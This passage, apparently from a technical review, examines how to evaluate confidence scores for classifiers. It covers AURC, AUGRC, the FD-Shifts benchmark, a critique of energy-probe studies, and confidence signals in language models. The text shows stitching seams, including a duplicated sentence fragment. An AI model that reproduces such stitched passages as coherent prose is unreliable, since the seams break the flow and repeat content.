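Researchers disagree about what to report instead. One option comes from selective classification, which lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Sort n answers from highest to lowest confidence, and let E_k be the number of errors among the first k. Answering only those k gives a coverage of k/n and a selective risk of E_k/k. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages:

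AURC = (1/n) Σ_k E_k / k

A readout is better when it ranks errors lower in confidence. For example, two readouts, P and Q, each rank the same eight answers, five correct and three wrong, from most to least confident. P ranks the errors 4th, 6th and 7th, and Q ranks them 2nd, 7th and 8th.

| Answers given | Errors with P | Selective risk with P | Errors with Q | Selective risk with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
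| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.38 |

The AURC is 0.198 for P and 0.264 for Q.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure for failure detection. They want to prevent silent failures, which are errors that reach the user without a warning. A method can do this by making fewer errors or by catching more of them, and they argue that a fair score should give credit for both. Reporting accuracy next to Type-2 AUROC would show both effects, but anyone ranking methods would still have to decide how much accuracy a given gain in area is worth. AURC already includes such a trade-off. In the photograph example, the new training can only make AURC worse, because moving 50 correct answers to the bottom of the ranking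 and making them wrong never reduces the number of errors among the k most confident answers.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare existing methods on this measure, including methods from four research fields that had rarely been compared with each other. They tested 12 confidence scores with convolutional networks and nine with vision transformers on six image collections, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They used ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes (such as new breeds of an animal) and entirely new classes.

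The maximum softmax probability, either from a single pass or averaged over 50 passes with dropout, was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes. No other method beat it across the whole range of test sets and shifts.

That summary slightly overstates how well softmax did. ConfidNet did better on the tissue slides, with an AURC of 0.0050, against 0.0101 for the single-pass softmax score and 0.0069 for the dropout version. But it did worse on the wildlife photographs, with 0.143 against 0.062 and 0.053. The alternatives sometimes beat softmax, but none did so reliably. The dropout version also usually beat the single-pass version, partly because it made better decisions.

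In the benchmark, rounding also lowered the softmax baseline's score. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's Type-2 AUROC was 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.859 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, which creates ties among the model's most confident answers. A new method could therefore appear to beat softmax by a wide margin only because the softmax scores had been rounded.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports in its literature review that elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax-based ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions that found no single best score.

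reports that elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax-based ones, and that a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions found no single best score.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a consistent improvement over maximum softmax probability. They kept each classifier fixed, so both readouts scored the same decisions. Their method takes the network's features for an image, removes the 512 directions in which features vary most, and measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the maximum softmax probability. Across five networks and 77 kinds of altered or unusual images, the combined score's Type-2 AUROC matched or exceeded that of maximum softmax probability alone in 379 of 385 cases.

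The gains were small. The average area rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one vision transformer, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, where softmax did worst. On the three networks with full results, only one of the 18 other methods beat softmax's average area, by 0.0002 on one network. Shin and Kim found that their method helped most where softmax ranked answers poorly. Some of those networks may have the fault that Cattelan and Silva repaired with a lower temperature or the logit margin. Shin and Kim tested neither repair, so it is unclear how much of their method's gain would remain when compared with either one.

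### The case for leaving accuracy out

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, regard AURC's dependence on accuracy as a defect. They give the example of an ensemble that is more accurate than a single network but no better at detecting its own failures. Its risk-coverage curve is lower, so researchers might conclude that its confidence scores are better. They therefore used the ROC area, along with the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%. They compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. As in the FD-Shifts benchmark, no method consistently beat softmax.

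Their objection is right, but the ROC area does not solve the problem. An ensemble makes different errors from a single network, so its area is measured on a different set of errors. If the ensemble has corrected the obvious errors, its area may even be lower, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. At least three of the nine methods require a specially trained classifier, which may also make different errors. The areas are directly comparable only for methods that leave the classifier's decisions unchanged, such as ConfidNet.

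Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of accuracy from AURC. If a classifier has accuracy a and its confidence ranks answers perfectly, its selective risk is 0 up to coverage a and (c − a)/c at any higher coverage c. The lowest possible AURC at that accuracy is therefore 1 − a + a ln a. Subtracting this from the actual AURC gives the excess AURC, or e-AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking.

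e-AURC is not comparable across networks of different accuracy, although Shin and Kim, who use it as their main measure, describe it as such. Random confidence has a selective risk of 1 − a at every coverage, so its e-AURC is −a ln a. This is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%, although the confidence is equally useless in both cases. Shin and Kim's comparisons within a single network are unaffected. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) divides e-AURC by the difference between the random and the perfect AURC, as Cattelan and Silva did, so that random confidence scores 1 and perfect confidence scores 0 at any accuracy. However, the scores of different classifiers still measure how well confidence detects different sets of errors.

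### AUGRC

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) agree that a score should count both accuracy and ranking, but argue that AURC combines them badly. For example, readouts P and Q score the same decisions, and each ranks the correct answer higher in 11 of the 15 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so both have a Type-2 AUROC of 0.733. Yet Q has a much worse AURC because its second most confident answer is wrong, which makes its error rate a half over the first two answers and a third over the first three.

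When 1,000 answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds almost 11 times as much to AURC as one in 500th place, so a few confident errors can decide a comparison. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that had higher accuracy and a higher Type-2 AUROC than another, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and the few most confident ones accounted for much of the difference in AURC. Those few images were ambiguous or mislabeled.

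Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, E_k/n, the share of all inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, and lower is again better. An error ranked first by confidence now counts only about twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

AUGRC has a simple relation to Type-2 AUROC. Averaging over all coverages is the same as using the confidence of a randomly chosen answer as the threshold. So draw two answers at random, X and Y, and use Y's confidence as the threshold for X. AUGRC is the probability that X is wrong and has more confidence than Y, counting a tie as half. There are two ways this can happen:

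- X is wrong and Y is correct, with probability a(1 − a). X then has more confidence with probability 1 − Type-2 AUROC.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)². By symmetry, X has more confidence half of the time.

Adding these gives:

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − Type-2 AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2

For P and Q, a is 5/8, so each has an AUGRC of 0.0625 + 0.0703, or 0.133. In the photograph example, the AUGRC rises from 0.023 with the old training to 0.028 with the new, so the extra mistakes no longer look like an improvement.

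If a is accuracy and A is the Type-2 AUROC, the slope of AUGRC with respect to accuracy at fixed A is −a(1 − A) − A(1 − a), which is never positive. Lower AUGRC is better, so higher accuracy at the same Type-2 AUROC improves the score, as does a higher Type-2 AUROC at the same accuracy. Two readouts that score the same decisions have the same accuracy, so AUGRC and Type-2 AUROC always rank them the same way.

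Traub and colleagues rescored FD-Shifts with AUGRC. The top three of the 13 methods changed on five of the six ordinary test sets, but no method consistently outperformed softmax.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC, which gives confident errors less weight, but chooses e-AURC because a confident error stays among the accepted answers even when the user raises the threshold. This concern is reasonable for someone who plans to accept only the most confident answers. But AURC also gives weight to coverages so low that nobody would use them, and measuring the risk at the intended coverage would address the concern more directly.

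### A worked comparison

The FD-Shifts results for CIFAR-100 include a case where accuracy and Type-2 AUROC point in opposite directions. ConfidNet had the better area, while softmax averaged over dropout passes had the better accuracy:

| | ConfidNet | Softmax with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| a(1 − a)(1 − Type-2 AUROC) | 0.0217 | 0.0231 |
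| (1 − a)²/2 | 0.0356 | 0.0300 |
| AUGRC | 0.0574 | 0.0531 |
| AURC | 0.0727 | 0.0670 |

Compared with dropout, ConfidNet's better ranking lowers its AUGRC by 0.0014, but its lower accuracy raises it by 0.0056. ConfidNet would need a Type-2 AUROC of 0.911 to match dropout's AUGRC. Dropout also has the better AURC, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the dropout baseline is superior.

This is correct as a choice between two complete systems. But dropout won by improving the decisions, so the result does not show that softmax is the better confidence readout. The benchmark also includes the negative entropy of a single-pass classifier that had the same accuracy as ConfidNet's on every version of CIFAR-100. At equal accuracy, ConfidNet had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.874 for negative entropy. The best system might use dropout for the decisions and a learned readout for the confidence,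 but the benchmark did not test that combination.

### What the area hides at a chosen threshold

The user of a selective classifier has to pick one threshold, and a readout with a good area may do badly at that threshold. P and Q have the same Type-2 AUROC and AUGRC. A user who wants three answers should choose P, which makes no errors where Q makes one. A user who wants six should choose Q, which makes one error where P makes two. P has the better AURC, but it is the wrong choice for the second user. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem with methods that do best at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%.

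Low accuracy can also make a target impossible to meet, whatever the Type-2 AUROC. If a classifier gets a share a of all cases right and answers only a share c of all cases, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed a/c. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases. Eight small language models ranked the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. Even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the best model could reach only 46% accuracy when answering a tenth of the cases. One of the models had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.90, which would look excellent if reported without accuracy.

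The threshold should come from separate data. Jaeger and colleagues tried an algorithm that looks for the highest coverage at which the risk stays below a limit. With ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 15%, thresholds chosen on validation images kept the risk on ordinary test images at or very near the limit. On corrupted images the risk began to exceed the limit, so a threshold needs rechecking when conditions change.

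### A protocol for comparing readouts

1. **Fix the decisions.** Run one classifier on the test set, save its answers, and have every readout score those answers. If a method such as dropout or an ensemble would change some of them, use the probability that it gives to the saved answer. Keeping only the items on which two methods agree is not a substitute, because it discards the errors that only one of them makes.

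2. **Tune on other data.** Fit any trained readout on items outside the test set, as Chapagai and colleagues did. The softmax baseline deserves the same care, including a tuned temperature and 64-bit arithmetic.

3. **Pair the items.** Use a paired bootstrap, and take the confidence interval from the spread of the differences in area. Traub and colleagues instead applied a significance test to 500 bootstrap samples as if each were a separate observation. With enough resampling, such a test can make almost any difference significant, however small the test set.

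4. **Report accuracy beside the area.** Give the number of errors as well, and the selective risk at the coverages that users are likely to choose. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and averages over the possible orders of tied answers so that the order of the file does not affect the result. Compare methods at the same coverage, since the same confidence value can mean different coverages for different methods.

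5. **If the decisions have to differ, compare whole systems.** Report accuracy, Type-2 AUROC and AUGRC for each, and do not credit the confidence readout with an improvement that may have come from the decisions.

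## A case study: energy probes against the softmax margin

In April 2026 Cacioli released two studies comparing the softmax margin with the energy probe, a more elaborate readout. The first, *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, concluded that the probe is roughly a noisy copy of softmax confidence. The second, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, found that this result depends on how the network was trained. Both report each readout's accuracy and Type-2 AUROC, so readers can check whether the AUROCs are comparable.

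### Predictive coding networks

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain, which on this view learns by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors. Researchers also use it to train neural networks. In an ordinary network, the input fixes the activity of every layer. In a predictive coding network, the activities are adjustable values called latents, and each layer predicts the latents of a neighbouring layer. The network's energy adds up the squared errors of these predictions, plus a term for the output:

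E = Σ_l ½‖z_l − predicted z_l‖² + output term

During training, the input and the correct label stay fixed. The program first adjusts the latents in small steps to lower the energy (this is called settling), then adjusts the weights.

Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, call a network discriminative if its layers predict upwards from the image to the label, and generative if they predict downwards from the label to the image. At test time the label is unknown, so the output is free to take any value. For a discriminative network, an ordinary forward pass then gives the lowest possible energy, as Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) gives the intuition that, with no label attached to the output, the network can only use its learned weights to produce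 one.

The network in the first study is only partly discriminative, although Cacioli calls it discriminative. A forward pass sets the latents and produces the logits, but the errors in the energy come from downward predictions.

### How the energy probe works

For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the probe sets the latents with a forward pass, fixes the output at 1 for that class and 0 for the others, lets the network settle for 13 steps, and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the probe's prediction, and the gap between the two lowest energies is its confidence. If "cat" had an energy of 25.0, "dog" had 25.3, and every other class had a higher energy, the probe would predict "cat" with a confidence of 0.3.

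The energy probe is appealing because the energy includes errors from every layer, whereas softmax uses only the logits. Cacioli had preregistered a different idea, that settling would reveal which answers were wrong. Cacioli dropped it when the latents hardly moved and arrived at the energy probe through exploratory work, so the first study's hypothesis about the probe was not preregistered.

### The argument that it reduces to softmax

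Cacioli argues that the energy for class k is approximately

E_k ≈ −log p_k + R_k + C

where p_k is the softmax value for the class, R_k is a residual, and C is the same for every class. C cancels when one energy is subtracted from another, so if class 1 has the lowest energy and class 2 the next lowest,

energy gap ≈ (log p_1 − log p_2) + (R_2 − R_1)

The first bracket is the log-softmax margin. Nothing in the training makes the second bracket track correctness, so Cacioli expected it to act as noise and make the probe perform somewhat worse than softmax.

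To see where −log p_k comes from, take the layer just below the output, which has 256 activations, h. Fixing the output at class k produces a downward prediction of these activations, t_k, which works as a template for the class. If the latents stay where the forward pass put them, the errors in the lower layers are the same for all ten classes. The output term is also the same, because it compares the fixed class with itself. Only the distance between h and t_k is left:

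E_k ≈ ½‖h − t_k‖² / 256 + constant

Now suppose that each class's activations form a round, bell-shaped cloud of the same size around its template, and that the classes are equally common. The squared distance is then, up to scale, the negative log probability of class k given h, plus a constant. The last assumption is that the network's softmax values equal these probabilities.

The most important of the paper's five assumptions are that the energy uses cross-entropy at the output (−log p for the correct class, the usual training loss for classifiers), that settling barely changes the latents, and that the template for the correct class matches the activations much better than the other templates do. Cacioli admits that the argument depends heavily on this last assumption and that the paper doesn't derive it from the training.

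Even if all five hold, the argument doesn't prove that softmax is an upper limit. Nobody trained R_2 − R_1 to track correctness, but if it happened to be larger for correct answers than for errors, adding it could improve the ranking. Cacioli reports that it had roughly zero correlation with correctness in the experiments, but they tested only one small network. The paper explicitly presents its result as an approximation, not a bound. However, Cacioli (2026) wrote in *IMA*, in the notes published with the code, that the paper "proves" the reduction and that softmax bounds the whole class of such probes from above.

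There are also two problems with the derivation. The first is that Cacioli attributes the residual mainly to the lower layers, but their errors can't differ much between classes if the latents stay put. Most of the difference between the probe and softmax must then come from the templates. Multiplying out the squares gives

energy gap ≈ [h·(t_1 − t_2) − ½(‖t_1‖² − ‖t_2‖²)] / 256

This is the logit margin of a second linear classifier, which uses the same 256 activations as the softmax but has its own weights. Oliviers and colleagues similarly describe purely generative networks as matching each image to the average image of each class. The two classifiers will sometimes choose different classes, which matters for the results below.

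The second problem is that Cacioli treats log p_1 − log p_2 as an increasing function of the softmax margin, which is true with two classes but not with ten. This difference equals z_1 − z_2, the logit margin, so even a perfect reduction would make the probe equivalent to the logit margin rather than the softmax margin the study compared it with.

### The first study

Cacioli trained a network with 2.1 million parameters from a single random seed and tested it on the first 1,280 CIFAR-10 test images. An epoch is one pass through the training images:

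| Network | Probe accuracy | Softmax accuracy | Probe area | Softmax area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 epochs | 37.4% | 69.8% | 0.647 | 0.802 | −0.155 |
| Standard, 10 epochs | 60.8% | 73.9% | 0.749 | 0.815 | −0.066 |
| Standard, 15 epochs | 65.5% | 77.0% | 0.754 | 0.832 | −0.078 |
| Standard, 20 epochs | 67.3% | 77.7% | 0.777 | 0.851 | −0.074 |
| Standard, 25 epochs | 69.9% | 78.2% | 0.766 | 0.871 | −0.105 |
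| Trained with noisy settling, 10 epochs | 58.1% | 73.9% | 0.753 | 0.829 | −0.076 |
| Decoder control | 71.1% | 71.2% | 0.767 | 0.777 | −0.009 |

The decoder control tested whether the result was specific to predictive coding. Cacioli trained an ordinary network for five epochs, froze it, and trained a separate set of downward weights to reconstruct its activations. The energy probe on this combination performed almost exactly like softmax.

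Two other attempts to improve the probe failed. Adding random noise to the latents during testing lowered its type-2 AUROC from 0.753 to 0.736 when the noise was small and to 0.509 when it was large. Averaging each weight update over ten noisy states during training changed the AUROC by only 0.0006. Predictive coding had not obviously damaged the softmax readout, which had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.853 for an ordinary network trained for 25 epochs.

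The paper gives no confidence intervals. The two areas at 25 epochs each have a standard error of 0.010 to 0.016 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The choice of test images is therefore very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.105, though it could explain the gap of 0.009 in the decoder control. With a single seed, we also can't tell how much the gaps would vary between training runs.

Cacioli also checked the assumption that settling changes little. Over 13 steps the latents moved by 0.00016 to 0.0021 on average, depending on the layer, and the energy fell by 0.08%. This supports the assumption for the probe as Cacioli ran it, but the latents may not have had time to settle. With the step size and momentum used, a constant gradient would move a latent by about 1.2 times the gradient in 13 steps. The gradients were 0.00013 to 0.0017, so the expected movement almost exactly matches the observed movement.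 The latents were apparently still moving at a steady rate when the program stopped.

Longer settling might therefore change the energies. Pinchetti and colleagues let a network trained on handwritten digits settle for 100 steps. Its energy and softmax values were strongly correlated before settling but less so afterwards, especially when softmax confidence was low. The energy was also better than softmax at recognising unfamiliar images. Recognising unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting errors on familiar ones, so this result doesn't show that longer settling would help the energy probe.

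### The preregistered follow-up

The second study asked whether the probe's disadvantage depends on cross-entropy. Cacioli preregistered it and used ten seeds for each of three kinds of network, all of about the same size as before:

| Network | Probe area minus softmax area |
|---|---|
| Standard, trained with cross-entropy | −0.082 |
| Standard, trained with squared error | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional, trained with squared error | +0.008 |

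The original result held across seeds. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error, which penalises the squared difference between each output and its target of 0 or 1, more than halved the gap. In the third condition, Cacioli used the bidirectional network of Oliviers and colleagues, whose energy counts errors in both upward and downward predictions, and the probe did slightly better than softmax on all ten seeds (p = 0.000027).

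The bidirectional network was meant to test whether more active settling would help the probe. Cacioli specified in advance that its latents should move at least ten times as much as the standard network's. They moved only 1.6 times as much, so this check failed, and the improvement can't be credited to settling. Cacioli concluded that cross-entropy was a major reason for the probe's disadvantage.

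The energy function suggests a simpler explanation for the third result. Cacioli gave the downward errors a weight of only 0.00001, and they made up less than 1% of the probe's energy. If the latents hardly move, almost all of the difference between classes comes from the squared distance between the logits z and the fixed output y_k, which is 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere:

½‖y_k − z‖² = ½(1 + ‖z‖²) − z_k

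The class with the highest logit has the lowest energy, and the gap between the two lowest energies is the logit margin, z_1 − z_2. The probe on the bidirectional network is therefore close to the logit margin, and the +0.008 mostly reflects the difference between the logit margin and the softmax margin. Cattelan and Silva's results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16 showed that either margin can be the better readout.

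Removing cross-entropy may still matter, as the second condition suggests. But the bidirectional condition also replaced downward templates with upward predictions, and that alone could make the probe match softmax. If a purely discriminative network used cross-entropy, its energy for class k before settling would be −log p_k, and the energy gap would again be the logit margin.

### The temperature sweep

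Training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as in the other two conditions. After seeing the main results, Cacioli tested how much this mattered by dividing the cross-entropy network's logits by a range of temperatures. The softmax margin's type-2 AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789. Cacioli estimates that logit scale accounts for about 66% of the gap between the probe and softmax, and that the other 34% is a real advantage in ranking.

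The temperature sweep compares different readouts of the same decisions, unlike the comparison between the probe and softmax. The fall of 0.052 in type-2 AUROC means that at least 5% of the pairs of a correct answer and an error went from the right order to the wrong one, although Rabanser and Papernot expected temperature to reorder very few examples.

The split into 66% and 34% is misleading, though. Large logits can raise Type-2 AUROC only by changing the ranking, so the softmax margin did separate correct answers from errors better at a temperature of 1.

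What the sweep probably reveals is the difference between the softmax margin and the logit margin. At a high temperature T, with K classes and an average logit of z̄, each softmax value is approximately

p_i ≈ 1/K + (z_i − z̄)/(KT)

so the softmax margin is approximately (z_1 − z_2)/(KT) and ranks examples like the logit margin. Raising the temperature further then has little effect. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses a similar approximation to explain why very high temperatures stop making a difference when softmax is used to detect unfamiliar images.

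The 0.789 is therefore probably close to the area of the logit margin, which the decomposition implies the probe should resemble. The probe's area in this condition was about 0.759, which is 0.082 below the softmax margin's area but only about 0.03 below 0.789, the more appropriate benchmark.

Cacioli suggests that softmax with an adjusted temperature may be a fairer baseline for networks trained with cross-entropy. That is reasonable if the temperature is the one that gives the best ranking on separate data. Choosing a temperature to match the logits of another network, as in this analysis, only weakens the baseline. The fall in the sweep also fits Cattelan and Silva's observation that networks with very high softmax confidence tended to rank their answers well, while the networks that benefited from a better readout had flatter softmax values.

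### Two sets of errors

The probe and the softmax margin make separate predictions, and Cacioli scored each one's confidence against its own mistakes. In the first condition of the follow-up, the probe was right on 69.2% of images and softmax on 78.5%. In the first study, after 25 epochs, the probe made 385 errors on the 1,280 images and softmax made 279. The areas of 0.766 and 0.871 therefore measure how well each readout detects a different set of errors, the problem discussed in the previous section.

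The gaps are close to zero where the accuracies match. In the decoder control, the probe classified one fewer image correctly than softmax, and the gap was −0.009. In the bidirectional network, where the accuracies also matched, the gap was +0.008. Every larger gap in the first study's table comes with an accuracy difference of at least 8 percentage points.

This doesn't show that the different errors caused the gaps in area. Between 10 and 25 epochs, the difference in accuracy shrank from 13 points to 8, while the gap in area grew from 0.066 to 0.105. Poor templates could easily make the probe worse both at choosing a class and at ranking its choices. Where the accuracies match, the probe may be doing nearly the same calculation as softmax. The published tables aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

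After 25 epochs, the AUGRC is 0.094 for the probe and 0.046 for softmax (lower is better), so softmax is the better complete system and the energy probe should not replace it in this network. But Cacioli wanted to know whether the energies contain information about errors that softmax lacks, and testing that requires evaluating both scores on the same decisions.

### The missing test

The missing test is to keep the softmax decisions and use the energies only as confidence. If softmax chooses class j for an image, the score would be

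confidence = (lowest energy among the other nine classes) − E_j

This equals the ordinary energy gap when the probe and softmax predict the same class, and is negative when they predict different classes. One would then compute its Type-2 AUROC on the softmax errors and use a paired bootstrap to compare it with the Type-2 AUROCs of the softmax margin and the logit margin.

The published figures give little indication of how this test would turn out. Even for a simpler readout, which gives high confidence when the probe agrees with softmax and low confidence when it doesn't, the accuracies are compatible with an area of either 0.45 or 0.95. After 25 epochs, softmax was right on 1,001 images and the probe on 895. The area would be 0.45 if the probe agreed with all 279 of the softmax errors, and 0.95 if it disagreed with all of them and the 895 images it got right were all among softmax's 1,001.

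A second test would compare two models that predict correctness, one using only the softmax values and the other also using the energy gap. A probe that had the lower type-2 AUROC in the first test might still improve the predictions if it detects different errors.

Neither test would require new training if Cacioli kept the networks, because the existing evaluation computes the ten energies and the logits for every image. Repeating the first study from scratch would take little compute, as Cacioli reports that all its experiments took about 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card.

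It is unclear how far these results generalise, because one person ran both studies, on one small network design and one image dataset. The standard network reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best predictive coding network that Pinchetti and colleagues trained reached 89%. Much larger networks are hard to test because predictive coding does not yet train them well. With ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, the best predictive coding variant in the same benchmark reached only 70%, compared with 93% for ordinary training.

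## Token probabilities and stated confidence in language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so checking its answer only means comparing two labels. A language model answers in its own words. Asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "That would be Paris" or a paragraph about the city's history. A grader, which may be a person or a program, has to decide whether each answer is correct, so the Type-2 AUROC depends on the grader as well as the model. (Open-ended answers also have no Type 1 d′, which rules out meta-d′.)

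There is no standard confidence readout either. Besides probes of hidden states, researchers use:

- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens
- a number that the model states when asked how sure it is
- a choice about the answer, such as whether to keep it or bet on it

For an answer with L tokens, the average log-probability is

(1/L) Σ_i log p(t_i | question, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens keeps long answers from ranking low just because they are long, but it makes the score depend on the wording. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3. If "Paris" is the whole answer, the average corresponds to a per-token probability of 0.3. If the model instead writes a six-token sentence ending in "Paris", and the other five tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the figure rises to 0.78, although the probability of "Paris" is still 0.3. Wording can also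 lower the score, for example when a sentence contains details that the model could easily have phrased differently. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* therefore describes this readout as a measure of fluency, not a pure metacognitive signal.

### Four models and 224,000 answers

That study, in its version of July 2026, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 3,000 from a second set called Natural Questions, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. These are the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

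| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Accuracy on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 80.1% |

Across the four models, those with a larger area gained more accuracy by answering only the more confident half of the questions. The study argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because it measures each gain within one model, but they still matter because a less accurate model has more room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Base could have gained at most 47.8 percentage points, and Gemma at most 37.3. As a share of the maximum, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 59%, the base model 55% and Gemma 47%. Gemma's confidence is the least useful of the three by either measure, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranks above the base model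 by share of the maximum and below it by percentage points gained.

The usefulness of confidence also varied by subject. For all four models, log-probabilities removed the smallest share of the uncertainty about correctness on science and technology questions. For Gemma, this share was 8%, compared with 28% on popular culture questions. Gemma's log-probabilities would therefore be less useful for filtering its science answers than its overall type-2 AUROC suggests.

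The way researchers sort the log-probabilities may matter as well. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli reported an area of 0.713 for Mistral at a temperature of 1. The next study reused the same trials and at first reported 0.855, with the same kind of grading. The earlier analysis had divided the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, while the later one used bins with equal numbers of answers. Ties are the likeliest reason for the gap, since confident answers bunch together and would mostly share a few of the equal-width bins. (Cacioli did report that the area hardly depended on the binning.)

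Ties could also explain part of the rise in type-2 AUROC with temperature in the earlier study, because higher temperatures spread the log-probabilities over more bins, which leaves fewer ties. In the later study, the information in confidence barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1 for three of the four models.

### A grader that missed long answers

Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* ranked the four models in exactly opposite orders by accuracy and by how informative their confidence was, largely because of the grader.

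A program graded each answer by comparing it with a list of accepted answers. It marked an answer correct if it matched one exactly or had a text similarity of at least 0.85. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total characters in both texts. "The capital of France is Paris" has 30 characters and shares five with "Paris", so it scores 10/35, or 0.29, and is marked wrong.

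Human checks of 1,200 answers showed that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's, because some models write longer answers than others. The July version also accepts an answer that contains an accepted one as an unbroken run of words. This raised agreement with the human graders from 0.76 to 0.86, and changed the results for TriviaQA as follows:

| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Accuracy, new grader | Area, old grader | Area, new grader |
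|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

Mistral went from the largest area to the third largest. The rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA, and it weakened to 0 on Natural Questions. Even the original pattern was weak evidence, because two random rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24.

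A grader's mistakes can push the area either way. Suppose that it never accepts a wrong answer, but that a share m of the answers it marks wrong are really correct. Then

measured area = (1 − m)A + mB

Here A is the probability that an accepted answer has higher confidence than a real error, and B is the probability that an accepted answer has higher confidence than a correct answer the grader missed. If the grader misses answers at random, B is 0.5 and the measured area moves towards 0.5. For example, when A is 0.80 and m is 0.3, the measured area is 0.71. If the missed answers all have lower confidence than the accepted ones, B is 1 and the measured area rises to 0.86, because the readout's low ranking of those correct answers counts as correct ranking.

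Something like this must have happened with Mistral. The new grader accepted 23% of the answers that the old one had marked wrong. If these had been a random sample of Mistral's correct answers, the old area would have been about 0.72. It was 0.855, so the missed answers must have had much lower log-probabilities than the other correct answers. Part of the old area probably came from separating short answers from long ones.

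Cacioli had noticed the problem in the earlier study, where a human check found that the grader missed 30.1% of correct answers. Cacioli argued that this would not affect the order of the conditions, because the same questions led to the same long answers at every temperature. That argument is reasonable for comparing temperatures within a model, but it fails for comparing models that differ in how much they write.

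The new grader is better, but in a further check covering seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. If those answers were a random sample of the correct ones, a measured area of 0.760 would correspond to a true area of about 0.82. That gap is as large as most of the differences in the table, so the new order of the models may not be final either. Before comparing models, researchers should check a sample of each model's rejected answers by hand, including some with low confidence.

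### Keeping an answer and betting on it

A user of a commercial model often can't see its token probabilities, so some studies ask the model to act on its confidence instead. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* gave 20 models 524 questions of six types. The four-level score from the keep and bet choices gave these results for eight of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | Change in accuracy when answering 70% |
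|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 0.717 | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 0.646 | +3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 0.617 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 0.539 | +0.3 |
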